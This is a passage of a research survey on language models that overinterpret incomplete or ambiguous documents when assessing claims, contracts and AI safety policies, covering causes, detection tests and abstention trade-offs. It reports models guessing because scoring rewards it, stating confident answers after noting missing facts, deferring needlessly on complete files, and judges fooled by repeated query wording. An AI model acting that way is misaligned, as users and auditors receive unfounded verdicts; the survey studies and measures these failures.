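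Estimating an error rate would require a random sample of contracts, including ones the VA's model didn't flag, with experts judging each from the full text. Researchers could also use the sample to help separate the causes of the errors. They could give the original model the whole contract, then rewrite the prompt to define its terms and allow "not enough information", and see which change removed the most errors. Much of this is feasible because Lavingia published a version of the script. Testing current models on the same sample would show whether they do better. The models in these cases date from 2023 to 2025, and there appear to be no published reruns of the grant or contract reviews with newer ones.

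## Why do models overinterpret?

Overinterpretation probably has several causes, and the best-supported one is training. Most tests of language models give no credit for admitting that a question can't be answered, so models score higher if they guess. When researchers rewarded models for deferring, the models did it far more often. Other experiments have shown that models can give a text a higher score because of superficial features, such as repeating the words of the question. Most of this work used small open-weight models. There is less direct evidence that models fill gaps with whatever is usually true, or that they have learned to agree with the person asking.

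### Marking schemes that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. An unsure student should always guess in such an exam. Developers who train and select models on such scores will tend to get models that guess.

Suppose an unemployment claim is missing a fact, and a model estimates a 60% chance that the claimant is eligible. The table gives the expected score for answering "eligible" under four marking schemes. Answering "inconclusive" scores zero under all four.

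| Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score for "eligible" | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.6 | 0% |
| 1 | +0.2 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.6 | 75% |
| 9 | −3.0 | 90% |

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points, and the chance of being right is p, the expected score is p − (1 − p)L. This is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

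Penalties alone wouldn't produce a good assessor, though. If 95% of claimants in this position turned out to be eligible, guessing "eligible" would have a positive expected score even with a nine-point penalty per error (0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = +0.5), but an adjudicator would still need the missing fact. For assessment tasks, "inconclusive" also has to be the correct answer in the answer key when a file is incomplete.

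Most benchmarks score answers as in the first row of the table. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that one gave very little. It also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher, but with one point off for each error, it would score −56 per 100 questions, against −5 for GPT-5-mini.

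Kalai and colleagues trace other errors to an earlier stage, when a model learns to predict text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. They proved, under simplified conditions, that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from this stage should get roughly a fifth or more of birthdays wrong. This helps explain why models invent facts, but it is less relevant when a model misreads a document in its prompt.

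### Has anyone tested the incentive?

The arithmetic shows that guessing raises a model's expected score, but not that this caused any particular model to guess. Training experiments come closer to showing that. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gave small Qwen3 models one point for solving a maths problem, nothing for an error and, in some runs, a fraction of a point for abstaining. On AIME, an American maths contest, 79.1% of answers were wrong when only correct answers had earned credit in training. When abstaining had earned 0.8 of a point, 8.9% were wrong, and the share of correct answers was only 3.1 percentage points lower. The prompt's instruction about how careful to be also changed with the credit, so the credit alone may not explain the difference.

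The reward can also make a model too cautious. In the same study, a small network learned to cross a maze but could choose an easy, safe exit instead. Under a standard training method, when the safe exit earned at least 0.3 points, the network soon took it every time.

AIME problems have answers, so those results concern difficulty rather than missing evidence. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions with missing information, which is closer to assessing an incomplete file. Two open-weight models were trained mainly on maths questions, some of which lacked a necessary premise, and were rewarded for abstaining on those. After training, the abstention rate on incomplete questions in maths, history, science and medical diagnosis rose from 21% to 64% for Qwen3-30B and from 19% to 53%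 for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

However, rewarding abstention might reduce guessing even if rewards didn't cause it. Better evidence that they do comes from Tülu 3, a model whose developers released copies from successive stages of its training. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested these copies in *AbstentionBench* and found that abstention got worse after the final stage, which rewards verifiably correct answers.

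That supports the incentive argument, but the same test also shows its limits. Abstention on questions with missing context, which are the most like incomplete files, dropped sharply at an earlier training stage, when the model was learning to imitate example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples included too few such questions. If they are right, models also overinterpret because their training included few answers that point out what a question is missing.

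### Text that looks relevant

Models can also mistake text that only looks like evidence for real evidence. Yu and colleagues showed this in a study of models that grade search results from 0 to 3. The table compares the models' grades with human grades on test collections from 2019 and 2020. The last two columns show the average probability each model assigned to its chosen grade in the 2019 collection, first when it correctly judged a passage relevant and then when it wrongly did so.

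| Model | Graded too high (2019, 2020) | Graded too low (2019, 2020) | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 62%, 67% | 8%, 5% | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50%, 51% | 12%, 8% | 0.902 | 0.881 |
| Mistral-7B | 54%, 55% | 10%, 7% | 0.939 | 0.932 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 47%, 45% | 10%, 7% | 0.977 | 0.976 |

All four models graded passages too high far more often than too low, and they were almost equally confident in both cases. When judging only whether a passage was relevant, they overrated 19% to 45% of passages and underrated 2% to 11%.

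The models had a similar problem when they had to choose the better of two passages. Yu and colleagues showed them each pair in both orders. For 24% to 45% of the pairs, depending on the model and collection, the model changed its choice when the order changed. In about three-quarters of these cases, it gave its choice a probability above 0.95 both times. When a model picked the same passage in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time. So the models rarely preferred the worse passage in both orders, and more often failed to detect that one was worse.

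To find out what drives the grades, the team had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the passages in the active or passive voice, shorten them, or expand them. They kept only the versions that Gemini judged to have the same meaning. Active and passive versions got nearly identical grades. Shortening a passage consistently lowered its grade. Expanding passages raised the grades of those the model had rated low, but sometimes lowered the grades of those it had rated high.

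The result for shortening is more convincing than the result for expansion. Yu and colleagues selected passages based on the model's first grades. If grades are partly random, low grades will tend to rise and high grades to fall on a second reading, even if the text hasn't changed. A shortened passage may also have lost details that Gemini's check missed.

One experiment added a sentence to the start of passages that both the human graders and the model had found irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version added only the query itself. Another added a sentence that used "goldfish" and "grow" as examples of words appearing together, but gave no information about fish. The last added a real answer that used neither word, stating that "these orange cyprinids" keep getting bigger throughout their lives.

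Irrelevant passages often got the top grade when just the query was added, and Gemma gave most of them that grade. Adding the meaningless sentence also raised grades, although Qwen's mostly stayed at 0. The real answer usually got only a 1 or a 2. Since nothing else in the passages had changed, the added words must have caused the higher grades.

The result may not carry over to policy assessment. The passages were short texts from the web, the team used one family of prompts, and the two larger models, Mistral and Qwen, were fairly resistant to the repeated query. But if it does, a company could improve its compliance score by repeating the regulation's wording. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns of a similar error in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, where governance-related language inflates coverage scores. However, it did not run an experiment that isolates the effect of the wording.

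### Filling gaps with what is usually true

A model that has learned what a certain kind of document normally contains may report that content even when the document it is given omits it or is unusual. The best evidence is Arbel and Hoffman's contract experiment, in which models often identified a hidden clause without being shown the contract, but did much worse on clauses that departed from the usual rule.

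*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) looked for a similar effect in policy evaluation, using 40 policies whose effects researchers have measured. One was a fine for parents who picked up their children late from daycare in Israel. Lateness increased, apparently because parents began to treat the fine as a price. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a total of 8,000 answers to questions about these policies, across five prompt styles.

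The prompts named the policy, country, year and outcome but included no evidence. The study therefore tests whether a model's expectations override research it may remember from training, but not what happens when a document in the prompt contradicts those expectations.

Even on that question, the results are mixed. In 26 of the cases, the models had to say whether an outcome would have risen, fallen or stayed about the same without the policy. They were right 69% of the time when the finding was counter-intuitive and 68% when it was obvious. If expectations were overriding knowledge, the obvious cases should have been easier. The paper's argument rests instead on the effect of asking the models to reason step by step, which raised accuracy by 27 points on the obvious cases but only 14 on the counter-intuitive ones.

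The form of the question may explain many of the errors. A model had to work out what would have happened without the policy, so the right answer for the daycare fines is that lateness would have decreased. A model that has learned that the fines increased lateness could easily give the wrong direction. Accuracy on this question was 39%, although the experiment is famous. The same mistake would also explain why the models got about a third of the obvious cases wrong. GPT-5.2 got 94.5% of the counter-intuitive directional questions right, so whatever the cause, it doesn't affect all recent models equally.

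Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a model a document that reports a surprising finding, then the same document with the finding reversed, and asking directly what each version reports. If the model misreported the surprising version more often, its expectations would be the likely cause.

### Does reasoning make it worse?

*AbstentionBench* found that training a model to reason made it less likely to abstain, even though working through a problem in writing before answering might be expected to help it notice gaps. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. In one, the model is asked how much medicine to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, but isn't told the dog's weight.

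AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they often invented the missing context. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions but left abstention the same or worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Size hardly mattered, since Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained at almost the same rate.

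Studies from 2026 found the same pattern in newer open-weight models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Performance dropped more between answerable and unanswerable questions for the reasoning versions. All of them abstained less reliably than a group of 83 people. The comparison somewhat favours the people, who had seen examples of unanswerable questions and could select "not definitively answerable". The models had to write their answers, though their prompt warned that information might be missing.

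Models often answer even when their own reasoning mentions that information is missing. Gu and colleagues checked whether a model's written reasoning mentioned the missing information and whether its final answer abstained. For every 100 incomplete questions, Qwen3-30B did not mention the gap in about 47, mentioned it but answered anyway in 32, and abstained in 21. Models that can identify conflicting evidence but still pick a side may be failing in a similar way. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but don't abstain.

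*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a question about the price of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate falls to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the question doesn't give the opening rate. Reasoning models typically identify the missing rate within a few sentences, then assume one, reason for thousands of words and give an exact price.

Li and Gu then trained Qwen3-4B on this one question. The teacher was a copy of the same model that had permission to abstain. Abstention on other unanswerable questions rose from 47% to 86%. When they put the opening rate back into the training question, abstention was 46%, so the gain depended on that fact being missing. Measurements inside the model suggested that its ability to detect gaps hadn't changed, but that it had become more likely to act on them.

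Reasoning itself is therefore unlikely to be the problem. The more plausible cause is that developers usually train reasoning on problems that have answers and reward the model for reaching them. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions, compared with 3% for the company's o4-mini, so a developer can evidently train a reasoning model to abstain often. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

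### Agreeing with the question

Models can overinterpret a policy when a question assumes something that isn't in it. For example, "Where does the policy commit to independent testing?" assumes that the policy makes such a commitment, and a model that accepts the assumption will look for the passage that comes closest to one. *AbstentionBench* includes questions with false premises, and many models answered them without pointing out the mistake.

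One proposed cause is that developers train models partly on human ratings. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that raters prefer responses that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters tend to prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so training rewards inventing a plausible answer over admitting ignorance. Either preference could encourage overinterpretation, but neither paper tested this on policy documents.

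He's study found that a claim in the prompt can change a model's answer. In one prompt, unnamed analysts argued that the policy had made no real difference, and the model had to state whether it agreed. Accuracy on the directional questions fell from 72% with a plain prompt to 34%. The models had no document to check the claim against, so some deference to supposed experts was reasonable. A model assessing a document in its prompt has less reason to defer, and might be harder to sway.

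Models don't agree with everything, however. When Purushothama and colleagues asked the instruction-trained Llama whether it agreed that a policyholder was covered, it almost always disagreed. When Xu asked models whether evidence pointed both ways, two of them rarely said that one-sided evidence did. A leading question can bias an answer, but it's unclear how much of the overinterpretation in ordinary assessments comes from models agreeing with what a question suggests.

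### Are models just being cooperative?

The explanations so far treat overinterpretation as a fault, but a rival view is that models read documents the way people interpret each other in conversation. Speakers leave out what they expect the listener to fill in. For example, someone who asks what a phone call costs may be happy with an estimate based on a typical rate. It would be tiresome if the listener asked about every omission. Tsvilodub and colleagues likewise argue that models shouldn't refuse every request that lacks a detail.

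The habit of filling in what a writer leaves unsaid works poorly in an audit. In conversation, both sides usually want the listener to reach the right meaning. But a company that writes "where appropriate" may benefit if readers assume it has promised more than it has, and an auditor's job is to notice that.

The view has some support, because models defer much more when told they may. In Li and Gu's test, adding two sentences that asked Qwen3-4B to answer if it could and abstain if it couldn't raised its abstention rate from 47% to 75% without any training. GPT 5.2 improved even more on the Colorado cases when its instructions mentioned missing information. Conversely, when Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, the share of questions it left unanswered fell from 63% to 1.5%. Much of what looks like poor judgement may therefore be a reasonable reading of a prompt that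 seemed to require an answer.

But cooperative reading doesn't explain why the models often give the payphone price as a fact. A cooperative person who assumed an opening rate would normally mention the assumption. Cooperative reading also doesn't explain why reasoning models abstain less than the ordinary models they came from when both get the same question.

Telling models how they will be scored doesn't remove the problem either. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how much credit they would get for abstaining. The models abstained more as the credit rose, but when it was equivalent to losing three or nine points for each error, all four made so many errors that they would have scored higher by never answering.

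Cooperative reading is probably a good explanation of how models respond to a question without context, but a weaker explanation of the errors that remain after someone has explained the stakes. Researchers could test it by presenting the same incomplete text once as a customer's question and once as a document under audit. If a model fills gaps only to be cooperative, it should fill far fewer in the audit.

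### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, the December 2025 version ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague because it has no numbers. Suppose a wrong answer earns no credit. If declining to answer earns a tenth of the credit for a correct answer, a model should answer whenever it is more than 10% sure, but if declining earns nine-tenths, it should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. Both policies fit the ranking, but models following them would differ greatly in how readily they drew conclusions from the same evidence.

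Kalai and colleagues argue that the right threshold depends on the use, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how much weight a lift can carry. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the research, acknowledges that most evaluations work against the company's stated aim because they encourage guessing over honesty about uncertainty.

The ranking also depends on whether an answer is correct, not on whether the file supported it. This matters for assessment because a lucky guess of "eligible" on an incomplete claim would rank above deferring.

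## How can overinterpretation be detected?

The most direct test is to take a case that the model can decide, remove the sentence that settles it, and ask again. If the verdict is still definite, it goes beyond what the text supports. The model's confidence is a poor substitute for this test because it is almost as high for wrong verdicts as for right ones. The test covers only missing evidence, so anyone relying on a model assessor also needs to check its quotations and compare its scores with those of experts.

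### Removing the fact that settles the question

A planted-gap test works like this:

1. Collect cases that experts agree the text settles, and run the model on them with "not enough evidence" as a permitted answer.
2. Have an expert find the sentence that each verdict depends on, and delete it.
3. Check that no other sentence gives the fact away.
4. Ask the same question again in a fresh conversation.
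5. Count the verdicts that are still definite.

Suppose a team does this with 60 cases and the model still decides 15 of them. The rate is 25%, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 37%. Halving that interval would take about 240 cases.

The third step is easy to get wrong. *PROSE* (2026), a study of models that predict criminal verdicts, notes in its instructions for cutting down the facts of a case that a legal condition still has support if a reader can infer it from the facts that remain. The same instructions also produce a useful control, a version of the case with only background or repetition removed. A model should keep its verdict on that version. If it defers, it may be reacting to the editing rather than to the missing fact.

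The team should also delete the sentence rather than reverse it. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) explains that withdrawing a statement doesn't assert the opposite. If a file no longer mentions whether a worker objected to a pay cut, the worker may or may not have objected, whereas a file stating that the worker didn't object is evidence against an objection.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues ran a version of this test on 300 real-world claims in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (November 2026). They removed all the evidence that annotators had gathered for each claim and left only passages written for other claims on related topics. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the open-weight Qwen 3.5 model with 9 billion parameters still gave definite verdicts on 43 claims (14%), and the 27-billion-parameter version did so on 21 (7%).

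The larger model appears twice as cautious, but part of the difference arises because it also answers "not enough information" too often when the evidence is complete. It gave that answer on 151 complete cases, although only 45 carried that label. It got 156 claims right, compared with 186 for the smaller model. A team that looked only at cases with deliberate gaps in the evidence would have chosen the less accurate model, so the results should include the complete cases too.

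Pavlíček and colleagues don't treat 7% and 14% as exact error rates, because a passage about another claim may happen to bear on the one being tested, and a model may remember the answer from its training. Using invented companies or unpublished files would reduce the risk of remembered answers. The gaps were also fairly easy to notice because the remaining passages were written for other claims, whereas the Colorado test left the rest of the file in place.

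Atanasova and colleagues found that fact-checking models noticed some kinds of missing information more readily than others, according to the other 2026 paper by Pavlíček and colleagues. A test that always removes the same kind of fact could therefore give a misleading rate.

Tests with planted gaps can't show how a model handles ambiguous or conflicting evidence. They also give credit to a model that defers for the wrong reason, unless someone checks which fact the model identified as missing.

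### Checking every quotation twice

An evidence trace links each point that an assessor awards to the words that earned it. The model supplies a quotation for every point, software checks that the quotation is in the document, and a person checks that it supports the point. Here is an invented trace for an AI company's safety policy:

| Point the model credited | Quotation it gave | In the policy? | Supports the point? |
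|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a summary of each evaluation | "We will publish a summary of every evaluation" | Yes | Yes |
| Independent testing before every release | "We intend to work with external evaluators where appropriate" | Yes | No |
| Board approval of every release | "The board must approve every release" | No | No |

The software would catch the invented quotation about the board. Only a reader would catch the one about external evaluators.

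One audit suggests that checking quotations with software does little on its own to ensure that a model's scores are right. In *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026), Gemma 4 31B scored documents about AI models and quoted evidence for every positive answer. All 2,589 quotations appeared in the source text, and further automatic checks, such as one for evidence taken from bibliography entries, affected only 6 of 1,447 scores. Yet when people scored a sample of 230 items, the model's score matched theirs only about 76% of the time. The model may have been too strict in some of the mismatches, so they may not all be overinterpretation.

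A second model cannot reliably replace the human reader. In the November study, Pavlíček and colleagues tested a procedure in which models proposed quotations for and against a claim, software confirmed that the quotations were genuine, and another model judged what each one established. The verdicts that survived were right 77% to 81% of the time, depending on which models were used. Using a larger judging model, or one from a different model family, did not make them more reliable. In an earlier comparison on 100 claims, the procedure corrected three of a single model's wrong verdicts, but when the researchers read the evidence, they found that two of the three corrections rested on faulty reasoning.

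In that procedure, the auditing model wasn't told which side a quotation was supposed to support, because models tend to shift towards a judgement they have already seen. People may do the same, so a human checker should also read the quotation and decide what it establishes before seeing the score.

A trace limited to supporting quotations will hide conflicts. A better format would use the labels in Xu's structural check (supports, refutes, insufficient or mixed), with quotations from both sides wherever the model answers "mixed". The trace would still contain only what the model quoted. A checker who reads nothing else will miss any later clause that cancels a quotation, and any points that the model should have awarded but didn't.

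### Comparing the model with experts

Comparing a model's scores with experts' shows whether the model is generous or strict, but a single average can hide overinterpretation. In this invented example, experts first labelled the state of the evidence for each of 100 items.

| State of the evidence | Items | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 60 | −0.2 |
| Missing | 20 | +0.4 |
| Ambiguous | 10 | +0.3 |
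| Conflicting | 10 | +0.1 |
| All items | 100 | 0.0 |

The model is slightly too strict when the text is clear and too generous when it is unclear. The two errors cancel exactly, so a pattern like this wouldn't show up in the results of *AIReg-Bench*, which reports one signed bias for each model. If the model has to give a verdict instead of a score, the team can report how often it took a side for each state of the evidence.

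The comparison depends on how reliable the experts' labels are. For *ES-Trace*, two people independently scored the same 80 items and gave the same score on 79% of them. A model that disagrees with one person on a fifth of such items may therefore be no worse than the other person. Experts can also disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient, which would make the rows of the table above harder to tell apart.

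*Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026), a report on a model built by the information company Thomson Reuters, describes a way to reduce such disagreement. Experts first separately score a small batch that includes difficult cases, then discuss their differences and revise the guidelines. After the full round of scoring, they discuss only the disputed items, and a neutral expert breaks any deadlock. The final scores become the standard for judging the model.

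Reconciling scores works well against careless errors and unclear instructions. But if two lawyers disagree because the wording is ambiguous, an agreed score hides the ambiguity that a good assessor should have reported. Taranukhin and Shwartz argue for preserving disagreement where the law is unsettled. A team can do both by keeping the original scores alongside the reconciled ones.

### Measuring a policy's ambiguity from cases

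*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, published in October 2026, is the source of the ambiguity score described earlier, which averages raters' disagreement over a set of concrete cases. In its method, DELTA, a rater who thinks the policy permits a case counts as 1, one who thinks the policy prohibits it counts as 0, and one who thinks it does neither counts as 0.5. If x̄ is the average, the disagreement on that case is

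d = 4x̄(1 − x̄),

which runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a policy promises outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and a company gives them one week with a finished model. If six of ten raters think the policy permits this, two think it prohibits it, and two think it does neither, then x̄ is 0.7 and d is 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.84. In a second case, the company refuses access altogether. If all ten raters agree that the policy prohibits this, d is 0, and the policy's score averages 0.42 over the two cases.

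Recruiting people for every policy would be slow, so the researchers also built an automated version. GPT-5 generates the cases and the raters' identities, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answers as each rater. The researchers compared its scores with human judgements of how 20 university speech policies applied to 20 real campus controversies. Thirty American adults, split evenly between Democrats, Republicans and independents, judged each policy. The automated and human scores had a moderate rank correlation of 0.48.

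Asking a model to rate each policy's ambiguity from 1 to 7 did much worse, and it still did poorly when the prompt told the model to imagine plausible cases and consider whether people would disagree about them. Working through actual cases seems to matter, probably because direct ratings reflect how a policy sounds. "A welcoming environment" sounds vague, but a precise-sounding rule can be just as contested if it depends on a disputed term.

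The researchers tested that idea with ten policies that sounded vague but that opposing groups should apply in the same way, and ten that sounded concrete but that the groups should apply differently. The automated version of DELTA ranked the first ten as the least ambiguous. Direct ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse order. Since the researchers designed the set to make direct ratings fail, the result shows that they can fail badly, but not that they usually do.

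DELTA also gives a policy that is silent on a point the same ambiguity score as one that splits its readers evenly, which matters for model assessors. If every rater thinks the policy neither permits nor prohibits a case, x̄ is 0.5 and d is 1, the maximum. The paper separates the two situations by dividing d into each rater's own uncertainty and the disagreement between raters. In the access example, these are 0.20 and 0.64, so most of the ambiguity comes from competing readings.

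DELTA scores are comparable only between policies that the same raters judged on the same cases. Because DELTA measures the policy text rather than the model assessing it, a team trying to detect overinterpretation would still have to give the model the highest-scoring passages and count how often it reports only one reading.

### Judging legal answers by their warrant

In September 2026, Taranukhin and Shwartz proposed judging legal answers by "warrant". Each claim that could change what a user does, such as a deadline or a right, needs a source that exists, supports the claim, applies to the user's situation, is still in force, and has the legal status the answer gives it. Annotators use one of seven labels to record how the source relates to the claim.

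| Label | How the source relates to the claim |
|---|---|
| Direct support | States it, and the user's facts meet the conditions |
| Inferential support | Supports it through a definition, cross-reference or exception |
| Partial support | Supports only a narrower claim, or one part of it |
| Contradiction | Refutes it |
| No address | Covers the topic but is silent on the claim |
| Out of scope | Doesn't apply, because of its place, date or status, or the stage of the case |
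| Unsettled | Conflicts with other valid sources, or none of them settles the matter |

Overinterpretation would mostly appear as a confident claim that the source only partly supports or does not address, or a confident claim about unsettled law. Labelling answers by these problems is more informative than labelling them "supported" or "unsupported" because it shows what to repair. For example, a partly supported answer needs narrowing, and an answer that relies on an out-of-scope source needs a different one.

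A separate set of labels covers what the system should have done: answer, narrow the claim, ask for facts, warn, abstain or correct a false premise. A good response may combine several. For example, suppose a tenant asks how many days they have to file a claim against a landlord who won't repair the heating. The system can't give a deadline without knowing the tenant's location, but it can explain the usual steps for requesting repairs and ask where they live and when they gave notice. A flat refusal loses marks for withholding that help. Under the proposed scoring, a response that states an unsupported deadline as settled law scores zero, whatever else it contains.

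In the earlier example of the appeal against the veterans' department, the 30-day rule only partly supports the model's answer, because the opponent is a federal agency. If the opponent were a private company, the same answer with the same citation would pass every check. Pairs of questions that differ in one such fact are a good way to test whether a model has noticed the condition.

So far this is a proposal with a small pilot. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote 18 short answers to six questions by hand and labelled the 42 links between claims and sources. They tested no deployed model, so the pilot does not measure how often models fail. They estimate that a first benchmark of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time. They would let a model suggest labels but have experts confirm the high-risk ones, because automated judges make the same mistakes as the systems they assess.

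Labeling the claims in an answer won't reveal missing claims unless the benchmark also lists what a good answer must contain. The method also fits statutes better than company policies, because fields such as jurisdiction and court rank are of little use for judging whether a company has promised something.

### Does the model name the missing facts?

Chen and colleagues include a "query sufficiency" test with 144 legal questions, each missing one to six important facts. In one, a goat has injured two farmhands, but the user doesn't mention which state's law applies or who owns the goat. A model gets credit for naming a missing fact, asking about it, or making its answer depend on it. Another model, Qwen3-235B, grades the answers.

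The score combines precision (P), the share of the gaps the model flagged that are real, with recall (R), the share of the real gaps that it flagged:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R).

The formula gives more weight to recall, so overlooking a real gap costs more than flagging an unnecessary one. Here are three invented models answering a question with four missing facts:

| Model | Real gaps flagged | Unnecessary flags | Precision | Recall | F2 |
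|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Thorough | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Recites a checklist | 4 | 6 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The checklist does best, which may be reasonable for a lawyer's first interview, where an unnecessary question does little harm. But all 144 questions leave something out, so the test can't show whether a model would recite the same checklist to a client who had supplied every fact. *CALRK-Bench* (2026), a test of Korean law, includes 49 controls among its 279 questions. In these, the model already has every statute it needs, and the right answer is that no other is necessary.

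Another weakness of the query sufficiency test is that a model gets credit for naming a missing fact even if it then gives a firm answer anyway, which reasoning models often do. It is also hard to tell how current models perform on the test, because the report's summary table gives only a combined robustness score, from 38% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 78% for Claude Opus 4.8. That score also covers a different skill, refusing to draft an argument that relies on an overruled case.

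### Separating disclosure from practice

Xu and colleagues built ES-Trace to audit what the developers of 26 code-writing models disclose about 20 ethical topics, such as wages, privacy and emissions. For each document and topic, the assessor answers five questions:

1. Does the document mention the topic at all?
2. Does it go beyond asserting that the topic exists or that someone considered it?
3. Does it specify an object, process or party?
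4. Could an outsider identify that object, process or party?
5. Does it provide something to check, such as a link, a figure or a named document?

The score is the number of yes answers in a row, from 0 to 5. A vague promise might score 1 or 2, even if the developer words it warmly.

The score measures how strongly a developer discloses a practice, not whether the practice occurs or is a good one. The paper on the StarCoder model scored 5 on fair wages because it reports paying $7.30 an hour. An Nvidia dataset description also scored 5 because it names the standards its contractor uses to set pay, although it gives no amount. Neither score establishes that the pay was fair. An assessor of safety policies needs to make the same distinction, because a detailed description of testing is evidence of good documentation but only weak evidence of good testing.

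The audit also found that whether information appears to be missing depends on which documents the assessor reads. The average score was 1.77 based only on each model's main information page, known as a model card, and 2.82 when the documents that the page refers to were included. Assessors that stop at the first document will wrongly report many items as missing.

Reading more documents creates a different risk. StarCoder2-15B scored 5 on emissions because its page links to a paper with emissions figures. But those figures are for two smaller models, and an estimate for the 15-billion-parameter model was promised for later. Every quotation was genuine, but the figures were credited to the wrong model. The researchers found the error by reading the documents themselves.

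ES-Trace also keeps only the highest score from any document, which can hide a conflict. For Code Llama, one document gives 65.3 tonnes of emissions for training nine models, and another gives 228.55 tonnes for twelve. Both may be right, but a reader can't tell from the score that there are two figures.

### What should teams report about a model judge?

A test result means little unless readers know which model, prompt and cases produced it. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes 45 questions for anyone who uses a language model as a judge, arranged on five cards covering the context, the criteria, the pilot phase, the final set-up and the evaluation of the results.

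Several questions bear directly on overinterpretation. Did the test set include hard cases? Did the team check that the judge is consistent and measures what it is supposed to measure? What do the criteria miss? Are there results for separate groups of cases as well as an average? Teams should also report the model's exact version, the date they used it, the full prompt and how they calculated the final score. Chehbouni and colleagues complain that many studies name only "ChatGPT", which makes them nearly impossible to repeat. They also warn that a judge that worked on one task may not work on another.

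The cards set no pass mark, and Chehbouni and colleagues argue that what counts as good enough depends on the task. None of the 45 questions specifically covers whether the judge could return an inconclusive verdict, or how often it did so when evidence was missing. A team could therefore complete every card for a judge that gives definite verdicts on most incomplete files, and readers would learn about the problem only if the team had chosen to test for it.

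## What reduces overinterpretation, and at what cost?

Models given clear instructions to defer decide far fewer incomplete cases, but they often defer on complete ones too. In the Colorado unemployment tests, the best balance came from a system that lists what the law requires, compares the file with the list, and decides only if nothing critical is missing. Larger models, extra rounds of argument and elaborate scoring schemes helped less, and some made results worse.

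### When is a verdict worth the risk?

An assessor that defers on every file never overinterprets, but it is useless. A rule that Chow published in 1970 sets out the trade-off. The assessor should decide only if the chance of an error times its cost is below the cost of deferring. If p is the chance that the verdict is right, that means

(1 − p) × cost of an error < cost of deferring.

Suppose an error is ten times as bad as a deferral. The assessor should then decide only when its probability of being right is above 90%, the same threshold that the nine-point penalty sets in the marking schemes described earlier. It only needs to know whether the probability is above the threshold, not the exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a threshold of 80%, where it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or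 96%.

Under this rule, an assessor should never defer on a yes-or-no question if deferring is more than half as bad as an error, because the more likely answer is right at least half the time. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) finds the same limit for systems that learn from examples, where abstaining helps only when the required confidence exceeds 50%. Deferring can harm claimants in benefits work. Magesh and colleagues report that fact-finding on a claim can take weeks, and the claimant may have no income in the meantime.

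The threshold can also differ between verdicts. If a wrong denial costs 20, a wrong approval 5 and a deferral 1, the assessor should approve when the chance of eligibility is above 80% but deny only when it is below 5%. (These costs are invented, and an agency would have to choose its own.)

The rule fails when the confidence figures are unreliable. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence in each of its verdicts on 100 files but is right on only 70. With the costs in the first example, the rule accepts every verdict, and the 30 errors cost 300. Deferring on every file would have cost 100. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

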